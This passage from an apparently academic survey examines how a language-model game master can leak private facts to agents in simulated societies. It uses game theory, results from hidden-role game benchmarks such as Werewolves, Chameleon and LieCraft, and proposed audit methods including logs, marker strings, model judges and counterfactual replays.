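### The same comparison with GPT-4o

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are several generations old, and a stronger model might reach its goals without seeing the other side's secrets. In *Resonant Minds*, Shangguan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to compare a single writer with separate agents, on 50 new characters and scenarios adapted from Sotopia. They left out the mind readers but added separate agents that explicitly infer what their partner believes, wants, intends and feels before replying. A model judged all the conversations, and 22 people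 rated a sample from three types of scenario.

| Measure | One writer | Separate agents | Agents that infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved, model judge (0 to 10) | 8.87 | 6.54 | 7.92 |
| Goals achieved, people (1 to 5) | 3.82 | 3.76 | 3.88 |
| Secrets kept, model judge (−10 to 0) | −2.33 | −1.77 | −1.01 |
| Secrets kept, people (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.41 | 3.84 |
| Preferred overall, people | 40.5% | 23.5% | 36.0% |

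In the model judge's scores, the single writer's advantage is as large as ever. The human raters saw almost no difference in whether the characters got what they wanted, although they still liked the single writer's conversations best. Zhou and colleagues also used a model as judge, so part of the gap they found may reflect what such models score highly. Their sale rates and the position of the friend's name are less vulnerable to this problem because they are more specific measures.

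Shangguan and colleagues also give an example of a leak that could pass for kindness. Kai tells Chen only that he has "a personal situation". The single writer has Chen reply "Family comes first", although Kai hasn't mentioned his family. A reader without access to Kai's profile would think Chen was being perceptive.

The agents that infer recovered more than half of the gap in the model judge's goal score while seeing only what they were allowed to see. Other parts of the system may explain some of this, since it also reads the partner's expressions from video, drafts several replies and picks the best. Still, good inference and leaked information can produce similar outcomes, so a rise in successful negotiations after a switch to a more capable model could come from either. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and no known study has repeated the three-way comparison with the leading models of 2026.

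### Worse off for knowing

Each leak so far has raised the number of agreements, but information can also make every player worse off. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a card game from Bassan and colleagues in which a card is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses the color aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If they name the same color, each gets $2. Otherwise, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

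When neither has seen the card, player 2 should name the color player 1 didn't name, and each wins $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true color and each gets $2. The other rows below follow from the same rules.

| Who knows the color | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3 | $3 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |
| Player 1 only, and player 2 is unaware of this | $6 | $0 |
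| Player 1 only, and player 2 is aware of this | $2 | $2 |
| Player 2 only | $1 | $4 |

In the harbour, the card could stand for which of two banks has the fish that morning. If the game master tells both boats the location, they crowd onto that bank and catch less in total. The agents would have spread out if they had known less, but a researcher might read the crowding as a failure to cooperate.

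The two middle rows differ only in whether player 2 knows that player 1 has been told. If player 2 knows, player 2's best reply is to copy player 1, and the information costs player 1 a dollar. If player 2 doesn't know, player 1 doubles his winnings. A leak from a game master is usually like the second case, because the other agents aren't told about it.

This distinction resembles an argument in Neyman's *The positive value of information* (1991). Economists had often noted that a player who learns more, while everyone else's information stays the same, can end up worse off. Neyman objects that this compares the equilibria of two different games. He places both situations inside one larger game, in which players are uncertain which situation they are in, and shows that the player who learns more is then never worse off at equilibrium. If this applies to simulated societies, when a private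 leak harms someone, that is usually not the recipient.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a different kind of loss in 1971, in which early news destroys an opportunity to share risk. Suppose either Ana or Ben will earn $100, with equal probability, and the other will earn nothing. If they agree beforehand to share, each is certain of $50. Suppose each values money at its square root, so an extra dollar means less to someone who already has more. Sharing is then worth $\sqrt{50}\approx7.1$ to each, and going alone is worth $\tfrac12\sqrt{100}=5$. If, before they agree, the game master's morning observations reveal who will earn the $100, the lucky one refuses to share, so each one's expected value before the news is only 5. This reduces the number of agreements, and the lucky agent looks selfish for refusing a deal it would have accepted without the leak.

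### Which way the bias goes

Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show with examples that extra information can benefit all players, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. The effect is more predictable in a few classes of games, such as zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. There, extra information such as a leak can't hurt the player who gets it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend this result to zero-sum games with infinitely many possible signals and actions.

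*Positive value of information in games*, by the same group as the 1997 paper, gives a condition under which more information benefits every player. Roughly, the game must have a single outcome that is best for everyone. That outcome is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. Games in which all players receive the same payoff meet this condition, and so does the stag hunt, where 4 points each is the best result for both hunters. The result doesn't guarantee that players reach the best equilibrium, since two cautious hunters may still hunt hares.

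Most simulated societies, including the mixed-motive scenarios in Concordia's contests, fall outside these classes, so a researcher cannot tell in advance whether a leak will raise or lower measured cooperation. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that the positive results of this kind cover single-step games in which everyone acts at once. Simulated societies run for many steps, and one agent's actions affect what the others see next.

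All of these results assume players who can ignore information that doesn't help them. Emmons and colleagues drop that assumption and study a player who usually picks the better option but sometimes picks a worse one. If such a player makes more mistakes with complete information, a partner who shares her goals may help her by withholding some of it. Language models are plausibly players of this kind, since an irrelevant word in the prompt can easily change what they write. Ana's model might handle her business worse after reading about Ben's, even when nothing in his business concerns her.

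## What leaked cues do to finding and punishing defectors

Agents that receive hints about who broke an agreement will catch the offender more often than they could using only the information they are permitted to have. This section bases its calculations of suspicion and punishment on probability and game theory. Its evidence on how well models find hidden opponents comes from hidden-role games run by ordinary code rather than a narrator.

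Suppose a fourth fisher, Dan, joins the bay. The posted total tells Ana that somebody has overfished, and she suspects Ben, Chloe and Dan equally, so she thinks it one in three that Ben is the cheat. The game master's prose then gives her a *cue*, a detail that is likelier when a particular person is guilty. Suppose the word is "nervous" again, at the earlier rates of 60 percent of days for a cheat and 20 percent for an honest fisher. Each independent appearance then triples the odds against Ben. After $k$ appearances the odds are

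$$\frac{1}{2}\times 3^{k},$$

which is 3 to 2, then 9 to 2, then 27 to 2. Ana's belief that Ben is the cheat rises from 33 percent to 60, 82 and 93 percent.

A description of Ben that omits the word "nervous" is also evidence, because it is half as likely if he cheated (40 percent against 80). One such description would lower Ana's belief that he cheated from 33 to 20 percent. Repetition can mislead her too. If the game master calls Ben nervous on Tuesday only because it did so in its Monday entry, the second appearance adds almost no evidence, but an agent that counts the two separately will still move to 82 percent.

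Suppose the game master describes all three suspects each day at these rates, and Ana accuses one it calls nervous, choosing at random when there are several or none. She would name the cheat 57 percent of the time after one day, compared with 33 percent without the cues.

### The probability of getting caught

Detection also affects whether anyone cheats. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Ana and Ben each decide every round whether to keep to their quota or overfish. If both keep to it, each gets 3 points, and if both overfish, each gets 1. If only one overfishes, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. After each round, the game continues with probability $\delta$.

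Neither player sees the other's choice, and both learn their points only at the end, so they cannot infer a defection from a bad score. Each defection triggers, with probability $q$, a notice that both players read. A round in which both cooperate never produces a notice. Both players cooperate until a notice appears and overfish in every round after that.

A player who defects once gains 2 points immediately, 5 instead of 3. With probability $q$ the notice appears, and the player then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is $\delta+\delta^2+\dots=\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation therefore holds if

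$$2\;\le\; q\cdot 2\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+q}.$$

We only need to check a single defection, because in a game like this, if no single defection pays, no longer series of defections does either. A more elaborate punishment would not help. No threat is harsher than permanent defection, because a player can always secure 1 point per round by overfishing.

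Rational agents can sustain cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least 0.8 when a quarter of defections are detected, or 0.5 when all of them are. In a simulation with a continuation probability of 0.7, they therefore cannot cooperate at 25 percent detection, but they can at 43 percent or more. A game master that keeps mentioning Ben's full boat to both players could raise detection that far. The researcher would then see cooperation even though the stated rules make it unprofitable.

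However, cooperation at 0.7 doesn't prove a leak. A language model may cooperate by default, without calculating what defecting would earn.

### When only one player gets the cue

Game theorists call the notice *imperfect public monitoring* because everyone sees the same signal, and the signal sometimes misses a defection. Under *private monitoring*, each player gets a separate signal and doesn't know what the others received. In Kovařík and colleagues' terms, the notice belongs to the public part of an observation, while a leak to Ana alone belongs to her private part. Such a leak therefore changes the kind of game as well as the chance of detection.

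The formula no longer applies to such a leak, because only a risk Ben knows about can deter him. If he still thinks that defections are discovered a quarter of the time, he overfishes at 0.7 as before. Ana now finds out more often and stops cooperating, so the leak increases punishment without increasing cooperation.

Ben also doesn't know why Ana has stopped. If a public notice later reports that she overfished, the record shows her as the one who broke the agreement, even though she was retaliating.

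Private signals also weaken the threat of punishment. If Ana is confident that Ben is following the agreement, she should take a single cue against him for a mistake, and she would lose 2 points in each later round by punishing him. But if she ignores such cues, they don't deter anyone from defecting. Theorists have found ways around this, such as letting players announce what they have seen. Simulated agents can do this easily, but when Ana announces a leaked cue, Chloe and Dan hear it as they would any other player's claim.

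### How well models find hidden opponents without leaks

No known study has varied how much a game master leaks and measured how often agents then find or punish a defector. Hidden-role games provide a no-leak baseline, the detection rates of models that receive only the information the rules allow.

He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, had ten models play 22 social games against each other. Each message is public, visible to one team, or private to one player. Before delivery, code checks who may see a message and adds it only to those players' buffers. Each player observes only what is in its own buffer. Players can still deceive each other or say too much, but no narrator writes prose that could expose a hidden role.

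In six of the games, a majority must find hidden opponents. The table shows how often majority players voted for a hidden opponent. In Resistance, players don't vote for individuals, so the table instead shows how often a majority player leading a mission proposed a team without spies.

| Game | Hidden opponent | Chance (%) | Lowest model (%) | Highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | kills villagers at night | 39–43 | 16 | 77 |
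| Undercover | holds a slightly different word | 33–44 | 38 | 99 |
| Spyfall | doesn't know the shared location | 36–39 | 31 | 64 |
| Chameleon | doesn't know the secret word | 25 | 6 | 82 |
| Insider | secretly knows the word that others must guess | 25 | 19 | 75 |
| Resistance | sabotages missions | 18–26 | 19 | 57 |

These ranges are so wide that a leak's effect could easily go unnoticed. Ana's 57 percent, achieved with a leaked adverb, would be an ordinary score in most of these games. Nine of the ten models failed to reliably beat chance in at least one game, so a high score in one game doesn't predict a high score in another.

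A high detection score in Insider can be misleading. The best detector was Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the ten models. Its players asked such poor questions that the insider usually had to name the word, which exposed the insider. One player then made the accusation, and the others copied it word for word.

In Werewolves, the two strongest models also improved over time. GPT-5-mini put 73 percent of its village votes on a werewolf on the first day and 86 percent on the second, as inspections and earlier votes accumulated. Gemma3-4B's share fell from 42 to 16 percent, perhaps partly because the scoring treats a vote for a dead player as wrong. Repeated leaked cues would probably help an agent like GPT-5-mini more than one that doesn't combine evidence across days.

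### Taking the conversation away

He and colleagues also replayed Werewolves without its discussion phase, using the same models, seats and roles. One villager, the Seer, can inspect a player each night, but without discussion the Seer can't share the result. The other villagers' voting accuracy fell from 53 to 40 percent, about the 41 percent expected from random voting. Villagers played by GPT-5-mini won 30 percent of their games, down from 96 percent with discussion.

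Removing the discussion also removed the players' chance to reason in writing before voting, so He et al. tried a third version in which each player wrote reasoning that nobody else saw. GPT-5-mini's villagers did no better, winning 22 percent of games. The gain from discussion therefore comes from what the other players say.

This result gives the clearest baseline for detecting a leak. On a first day without discussion, an ordinary villager knows only who died and has no evidence about who the werewolves are. If a language model narrated the same game and villagers voted for werewolves well above chance that day, a leak in the narration would be the most likely explanation.

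### Guessing every role

Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, tested detection in Secret Hitler, a board game set in a parliament with a secret fascist minority. In each round the players elect a president and a chancellor, who draw policy cards in secret and enact one. Enacting a fascist policy is weak evidence against the two, since they may have drawn only fascist cards. Each game had three liberals, one fascist and Hitler, who is on the fascist side. Each model played with four other players, whose moves came from a fixed program and whose chat came from a language model.

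After each round, Bauer privately asked the model what role it thought each other player had. When playing as liberals, the five models were right between 14 and 44 percent of the time. Only Qwen3 32B and R1 Distill 70B beat the 37.5 percent that Bauer gives for a player who guesses at random in the right proportions.

That comparison understates how well the models identified roles, because they were allowed to answer "unknown", which counted as wrong. The overall score is also a poor measure of detection, because two of a liberal's four fellow players are also liberals. A player who called everyone liberal would score 50 percent, more than any of the models, without finding an enemy. R1 Distill 70B identified the fascist 61 percent of the time and Hitler 36 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing in proportion to the number of players in each role. The stronger models'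 accuracy rose over the first five or six rounds and then levelled off.

The prompt alone also changed the results. Llama 3.3 70B identified 43 percent of roles with a plain prompt and 37.5 percent when Bauer had it reason before each action and keep a memory of its reflections. Researchers comparing two simulations would need to use the same prompt in both before attributing a difference of that size to a leak.

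### Secret choices and a public result

The game in *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the fishers' situation. Five players each secretly choose to cooperate or defect at the start of a mission. In each event everyone plays a card face down, and the game reveals the five cards in shuffled order. The players see which cards were played but not who played them, much as the harbour office posts only the total. Bad luck can also force a cooperator to play a harmful card. Even if all five players cooperate and play as well as possible, they have about a 9 percent chance of playing three harmful cards in a mission, the number that would earn a lone defector the sabotage bonus.

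Olson and colleagues scored accusations so that blind guessing earns little. With one defector among a player's four opponents, a correct accusation earns 4 points, a false one costs 1.25, and accusing nobody earns 0.5. A random accusation is worth

$$\tfrac14\cdot 4-\tfrac34\cdot 1.25\approx 0.06.$$

The 12 models averaged roughly 1.1 to 1.7. If every mission had one defector and every cooperator accused somebody, the accusations would have been right 45 to 56 percent of the time, about twice the chance rate. The number of defectors varied, so these percentages are only a guide.

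Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most accurate accusations, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best as a defector. Models that were better at accusing also tended to be better at defecting, so upgrading every agent at once may have little effect on how many defectors they catch. After each mission, a generated summary replaces the history in a player's prompt, so these scores are a leak-free baseline only if each summary is limited to what that player saw.

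### How much a clue can hide

In The Chameleon, all players see a list of words, and all but one, the chameleon, know which word is the secret one. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. A caught chameleon still wins by guessing the secret word, so the others must give clues that let them recognize each other without revealing the word.

Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, calculated how well any strategy could do. Suppose there are $N$ players and $K$ possible words, and the players' clues hardly depend on the secret. Let $\alpha$ be the largest difference between the clue distributions for any two words, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Against a chameleon who plays well, the others then win with probability at most

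$$\frac1N+\frac{N-1}{N^2}\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)\,\alpha}{K}}.$$

With four players and clues that carry no information ($\alpha=0$), the limit is 25 percent. Players who beat that limit against a strong chameleon must be identifying it some other way. Likewise, if nothing Ana is allowed to perceive depends on who cheated, she can't do better than chance at identifying a cheat who behaves like the other fishers.

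At the other extreme, if each secret word produces clearly different clues, the chameleon can work out the word, and the others' chance of winning shrinks exponentially as players are added. Karabag and colleagues also constructed an intermediate strategy, in which each clue rules out a fixed number of words but never the secret one. The chameleon has to do the same without knowing the secret word, so it may rule that word out by accident. With four players and 15 words, the others win at least 33 percent of games this way. The strategy relies on a code that the players agree on beforehand, which ordinary players don't have.

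Karabag and colleagues then had six models play 100 games each with four players and 16 words. When GPT-5 was the chameleon, the other players caught it in between 23 percent (Qwen3 32B) and 64 percent (GPT-5) of games, compared with 25 percent by chance. But they won only 0 to 6 percent of games, because the caught chameleon nearly always guessed the secret word. They would have won 23 percent if they had given no information and voted for a fixed player.

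Detection also depended on which model played the chameleon. Gemini 2.5 Pro players caught a chameleon played by their own model in 57 games and one played by GPT-5 in 35. Changing the model behind a defector can therefore shift the detection rate by more than 20 points, about as much as the leaked adverb shifted Ana's.

### Players who give themselves away

The players in these games usually leaked the secret through what they said. When Karabag and colleagues showed a GPT-4.1 chameleon only the first clue from another GPT-4.1 player, it picked the secret word from 16 options about 85 percent of the time.

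In SocialGym's version of the game, five of the ten models gave the secret word as their clue in some games, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in every game. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did, but GPT-5-mini's players named the word in the later discussion in 70 percent of games, and GPT-4o's in 96 percent. In one game, GPT-5-mini's players gave careful hints, but then one explained that "the clues scrum, tackle, ruck and lineout all point to rugby". When asked to justify their suspicions, the players showed how each clue fitted the word. The caught chameleon guessed the word in 63 percent of games where somebody had named it, and in 15 percent where nobody had.

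The prompt may have contributed, because it didn't warn the players that the chameleon would read the discussion. Still, the rules made the discussion public and the code delivered it correctly. An audit that blamed the game master whenever a secret reached the wrong player would misjudge all of these cases.

The order of events also affects whether a statement counts as a leak. In Spyfall, He and colleagues counted 91 games in which a player who knew the location named it in public. In 15 of them the spy had named it first, so the other player was only repeating a correct guess. Similarly, if Ana mentions Ben's 16 boxes and Ben answers "Yes, sixteen", his reply isn't how she found out.

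Defectors also expose themselves. Olson and colleagues report that models of up to 20 billion parameters struggled with LieCraft and sometimes announced that they were defectors. In SocialGym, GPT-5-mini's werewolves gave themselves away less directly, by following a strategy guide that the model had written for itself. The guide recommended calling a trial vote to see who would defend the target. Both werewolves did this on the first day in 95 percent of games, which made them easy to spot, and they won 18 percent of games instead of 37 percent.

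Bauer describes a case where blame is harder to assign. Reasoning models, especially Qwen3 32B, sometimes leaked their private reasoning into the public chat. Some of it was mixed into the message, and some appeared because the output was cut off before the model marked the end of its thinking. The other players saw text that the character never said. In a simulated society, the fault would lie partly with the program that passed the text on, because its job is to separate speech from thought.

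Asking agents to be more discreet can make defectors harder to catch. When Karabag and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B players to be as cryptic as possible, the caught chameleon guessed the secret word 68 percent of the time instead of 86. But the players caught it in only 22 games out of 100 instead of 44, because vague clues make it harder for honest players to recognize each other. The instruction barely affected Qwen3 32B.

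### Invented cues and false accusations

A game master may also call Ben nervous for no reason. The narrator in Bronder's text adventure made up facts that players could act on in about half of its games. A cue that is equally likely whether or not Ben cheated should leave Ana's estimate that he did at 33 percent. If she reads it as a real sign, seeing it three times raises her estimate to 93 percent, but her accusations are still wrong two times in three.

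Invented cues also make cooperation harder to sustain. Return to the two-player dilemma and let $f$ be the probability that a notice appears after a round in which both cooperated. Let $W$ be the amount by which continued cooperation is worth more than permanent defection. It consists of 2 points now plus the same advantage next round, if the game continues and no false notice appears:

$$W=2+\delta(1-f)W,\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=\frac{2}{1-\delta(1-f)}.$$

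A defection gains 2 points and raises the chance of losing $W$ from $f$ to $q$. It doesn't pay if $\delta(q-f)W\ge 2$, which simplifies to

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+q-2f}.$$

False notices count twice against cooperation, because they make honesty less valuable and notices less informative. Suppose notices follow 60 percent of defections. With no false notices, cooperation requires a continuation probability of at least 0.625, so it holds at 0.7. If notices also follow 20 percent of honest rounds, the minimum rises to 0.83, which is higher than the 0.8 required when notices are never false but catch only a quarter of defections. At 0.7, cooperation survives only if false notices follow fewer than about 9 percent of honest rounds.

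Permanent punishment is a poor response to noisy signals because an honest pair will eventually trigger it. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that a cartel whose members see only the market price can sustain its agreement through price wars of limited length. These wars break out when the price falls, even though every member has kept to the agreement. A working system can therefore punish the innocent, so a false accusation alone doesn't show that the game master invented something.

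One agent's mistake can also spread to the rest of the group. A study by He and colleagues looked at two games in which players vote each other out, Survivor and Dead Last. After one player called for a vote against someone, 65 percent of the others' votes went to that person, compared with the 24 percent expected by chance. If the game master invents a nervous look for Ben in Ana's observation and she accuses him, Chloe and Dan may turn against him even though their own observations contained no false cue.

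## Auditing each agent's observations against the intended information structure

When Ana accuses Ben, the transcript doesn't show whether her model reasoned well, the game master told her about his catch, or the game master invented a nervous look. A researcher can separate these cases only by comparing what Ana received with what she was allowed to know. No known study reports such an audit for a game master that writes prose. A workable procedure can borrow from audits of office software agents, simulations in which ordinary code controls who sees what, and computer security theory.

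### A table that a program can check

For an audit, the fishers' table needs another column for the kind of wording that would reveal each fact. It also needs a row for the 16 boxes Ben actually lands. The original table includes his plan to land 16 boxes, but that is a separate fact.

| Fact | Who may know it, and from when | What would give it away to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ben plans to land 16 | Ben from when he forms the plan, Chloe from the offer | the figure, or a sign that he means to break the agreement |
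| Ben offers Chloe 3 boxes | Ben and Chloe from the offer | the boxes, a debt, or the reason for Chloe's silence |
| Ben lands 16 | Ben and Chloe from the landing | the figure, his full boat, or talk about his catch |
| The total is 36 | everyone from the posting | any mention of it before the posting |

It is not always obvious what an agent should know. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested AI agents that cooperate on office tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive fields, of which the task required three. Two professionals from the relevant industry rated how necessary each field was, and a field counted as required only if both rated it at least "probably required". Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.75 and 0.82 in the four industries, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means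 complete agreement.

Before the first run, two people can separately fill in a simulation's table using the same method. If they disagree about whether Ana can see how low Ben's boat sits in the water, the designer has to decide, because no later check can settle the question.

The table can't include facts that first appear during the run. If the game master makes up a debt that Ben owes the harbour office, nobody has specified who may know about it. A cautious default is to treat each new fact as private to the agents who were present when it came up.

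### A log of every prompt and recipient

For every model call, the program should store the complete prompt (including any retrieved memories), the output, the model version and the sampling settings. For every observation, it should store the recipient and the step. It should also record when the game master sends an agent nothing, since a missing observation can reveal a secret.

A researcher looking for leaks can concentrate on the observations whose prompts contained something Ana shouldn't know. If Ben's plan is in the prompt that produces Ana's observation, the observation may or may not reveal it. But if neither the plan nor any text derived from it influenced the prompt or the decision to write to her, the observation can't leak the plan.

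An audit that reads only the final text can miss many leaks. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' multi-agent runs, the final output leaked a sensitive field 27.2 percent of the time, and messages between agents leaked one 68.8 percent of the time. Counting the agents' shared memory too, 68.9 percent of runs leaked somewhere. An audit of final outputs would therefore have missed leaks in 41.7 percent of all runs, or about 60 percent of the runs that leaked. Their definition of a leak is strict and includes one agent passing sensitive data to another unnecessarily, even inside the same system.

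In a simulated society, the agents' conversation is the equivalent of the final output. An auditor who reads only that conversation would miss an observation that revealed Ben's catch to Ana if she used the information without mentioning it. Even a complete log shows only what Ana received, not what she would have received if the secret had been different.

### What ordinary code can check

A program can compare the recipient and time of every observation with the table. This catches a game master that sends Ana the event statement about Ben's offer, or that sends Chloe the total before the harbour office posts it.

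Checks like these cover most of the risk when code also writes the observations. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-player Werewolf game in which only the game engine stores the hidden roles. Before each decision, code assembles a player's view from the public events, that player's private events, the list of living players and the legal moves. It converts the view into plain text data, so the player's model can't follow a link back to the engine's records. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market of AI companies, regulators and funders, in which code similarly separates public information, each actor's private information and a ground truth that no actor's prompt may contain. In both systems, a programmer can read the function that builds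 a view and test it like any other code.

Recipient lists don't reveal a leak when Ana is supposed to receive a text but the text says too much. To look for such leaks, the researcher can plant a *marker string*, a word that occurs nowhere else, inside a private fact. Suppose Ben makes his private offer beside a boat called the *Quillhaven*. If that name appears in one of Ana's observations, text from the offer has reached her.

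El Yagoubi and colleagues compared detection methods on 1,000 passages. Searching for markers produced no false alarms but found only 8 percent of the leaks. Adding searches for standard formats, such as credit card numbers, raised this to 18 percent. A language model acting as judge found 92.6 percent of the leaks, with false alarms on 6.2 percent of the clean passages. Most leaks were paraphrases, and a game master that writes prose paraphrases constantly. A marker can show that the program sends private text to the wrong agent, but the absence of one is weak evidence that no hints leaked. A marker such as an odd boat name may also change what the model writes, so runs with markers should be separate from those that produce the study's results.

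### A model judge and human labels

A judge for the fishers would receive the table, the history that Ana is allowed to know, and one of her observations. It would decide whether the observation contains anything that she could not have perceived and that points to a private fact, and quote any such passage.

El Yagoubi and colleagues set their judge's sensitivity using 200 passages labeled by an expert. At a threshold of 0.60, the judge missed 2.8 percent of leaks and raised false alarms on 12.4 percent of clean passages. At 0.85, it missed 21.3 percent and raised false alarms on 1.2 percent. They chose 0.72, which kept false alarms below 5 percent in this sample.

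Fewer of the same judge's flags are correct where leaks are rare. About half of the passages in their comparison of methods contained a leak, judging from the error rates they report. Suppose 10 of Ana's 1,000 observations leak. A judge that finds 92.6 percent of leaks and wrongly flags 6.2 percent of clean texts would flag about 9 real leaks and 61 harmless observations, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. A person then has to read all the flagged texts, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones to look for leaks the judge missed. El Yagoubi and colleagues had an expert review 100 detected leaks, and the expert confirmed 94, but that check covered only flagged passages.

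Different judges can also disagree widely. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, last revised September 2026), a review of simulated-society research, had six models decide whether the prompts of published simulations steered agents toward the expected result. GPT-5.6 Terra cleared 28 percent of the studies it could assess, and Gemini 3.7 Flash cleared 73 percent. On 33 simulations that people had also judged, the models' kappa with the human verdict ranged from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, and averaged 0.49. The models often objected to personality descriptions that human experts considered necessary. A researcher who used only one of these models, without human labels, could have reported very different rates depending on the model.

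Human labels can't settle every case either. Nobody can tell from a single observation whether the word "nervous" is a leak, because the game master might have written it no matter who had cheated. Judges, human or not, are best at finding secrets that an observation states outright.

### Changing the secret and replaying the scene

To find out whether an observation depends on a secret, the researcher can regenerate it with the secret changed. For one of Ana's observations, the replay works as follows:

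1. Restore the game master's state from the log, as it was just before it wrote to Ana.
2. Change the private fact in every record that the game master can read, including its memory, the event statements and the components' texts.
3. Check that everything Ana may know is the same in both versions.
4. Generate the observation many times from each version, with the same model and settings.
5. Compare the two sets of texts.

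The third step determines which facts the researcher may change. On the evening before the landing, nothing Ana may know depends on Ben's plan, so the researcher can change it from 16 boxes to 10 without changing anything else. After the landing, the plan has affected the posted total, so the researcher must also change another fact to keep that total the same.

| Version | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Posted total | Usable as a comparison |
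|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 10 | 16 | 10 | 36 | |
| Ben and Chloe swap | 10 | 10 | 16 | 36 | yes |
| Both overfish | 10 | 13 | 13 | 36 | yes |
| Ben keeps his word | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | no |

The last version also changes the posted total, which Ana is allowed to know, so a difference between her texts would show only that the game master is working as intended.

The edited scene must also make sense. If Chloe overfished but the memory still contains Ben's bribe, the game master's records conflict and it may write something strange, which the researcher would mistake for a leak. The swapped version should therefore have Chloe offer the bribe to Ben. Some scenes have no valid counterpart. If Ben has boasted about his 16 boxes within Ana's hearing, she may know about them, and the researcher can't change them without changing what she heard.

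Comparing two batches from the original scene gives a baseline for random variation. If a classifier appears to tell them apart, the comparison method is faulty.

Zhang's net use is a narrow version of this test because it counts only replies that name the hidden fact. Holtzman and West's experiment, in which a reader chooses between two possible secrets, is closer to a general version. For the fishers, the researcher would give a reader Ana's permitted history and one observation, and ask whether Ben or Chloe overfished. A classifier trained on some of the regenerated texts and tested on the rest can do the same job, and may pick up patterns that a model reading the texts misses. If the two versions are equally common, accuracy reliably above 50 percent shows a leak with either method, but accuracy near 50 percent may only mean that the guesser is weak.

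### The test as a formula

Let $h$ be everything Ana may know up to a given moment, including her own actions, and let $s$ be the private fact. The game master passes if, for every observation $o$ it could write,

$$P(o\mid h,s)=P(o\mid h,s')$$

for any two private facts $s$ and $s'$ that are both compatible with $h$. For Ana after the posting, "Ben 16, Chloe 10" and "Ben 10, Chloe 16" are compatible with a total of 36, while "Ben 10, Chloe 10" is not. Sending nothing counts as one of the possible observations.

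The history $h$ contains what Ana is allowed to know, which can differ from what she has received. If an observation on Monday already leaked Ben's catch, a replay of Tuesday that keeps Monday's text in the game master's prompt will measure only what Tuesday adds. The model may also copy Monday's clue into both versions. The replays should therefore start with the first observation that could have leaked.

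The idea goes back to computer security. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined *noninterference* as the condition that nothing one group of users does affects what another group can see. One way to check this is to delete all of the first group's commands from the record, run the system again, and confirm that the second group's view is unchanged.

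Applied literally, this would fail any harbour that posts a total, because without Ben's landing Ana would see a total of 20 instead of 36. Security researchers call such a deliberate release of information *declassification*, and a test has to make an exception for it. Holding $h$ fixed makes that exception by limiting the comparison to versions of the world with the same published total. Goguen and Meseguer could also compare single outputs instead of probabilities, because their systems produced a fixed output for each input.

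*Opacity* is a weaker requirement. Mu and Pang (2023), in *On Observability Analysis in Multiagent Systems*, call a property of a system's behavior opaque to an observer if, for every course of events with the property, there is another without it that looks the same to that observer. They also measure how far a system falls short of opacity as the probability that the observer can be certain the property holds.

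The paper's example is an election with three voters who choose candidate X with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3. If voter 2 can see voter 1's ballot, she is certain that X has won whenever both of them chose X, which happens with probability 1/4. The paper and its software both give this figure. However, according to the paper's table of what each voter sees, voter 2 can't see voter 1's ballot. If so, her own vote could never settle the result, and the probability should be zero. An audit can go wrong in the same way if the information structure in the code differs from the one the researcher intended.

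Ana's observations can be opaque and still leak. At the earlier rates of 60 and 20 percent, the word "nervous" can appear or be missing whoever cheated, so Ana is never certain. The game master therefore passes the opacity test, but it fails the formula above because the two rates differ. Mu and Pang's method also requires a finite model of the system, and the check can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The method could verify code that hands out fixed messages, but nobody can list every paragraph that a language model might write, so for prose the researcher has to estimate the probabilities from samples.

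### The size of a leak in bits

Information theory measures how much an observation reveals. Finding out which of two equally likely people overfished is worth exactly one bit. If somebody who reads the observation guesses correctly with probability $a$, then the observation carries at least

$$1-H(a)\ \text{bits},\qquad H(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

$H(a)$ is the uncertainty left for a guesser who is right with probability $a$. At 75 percent accuracy it is 0.81 bits, so the observation carries at least 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. This lower bound is zero at 50 percent accuracy and one bit at 100 percent. It follows from Fano's inequality, which links a guesser's error rate to the information available.

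Ana's confidence on a given day can differ from her accuracy over all days. When she reads the word "nervous", she is 75 percent sure of Ben. On other days she can suspect Chloe only with less confidence, so she would be right 70 percent of the time overall. That accuracy implies at least 0.119 bits of information per observation, and the exact amount is 0.125 bits.

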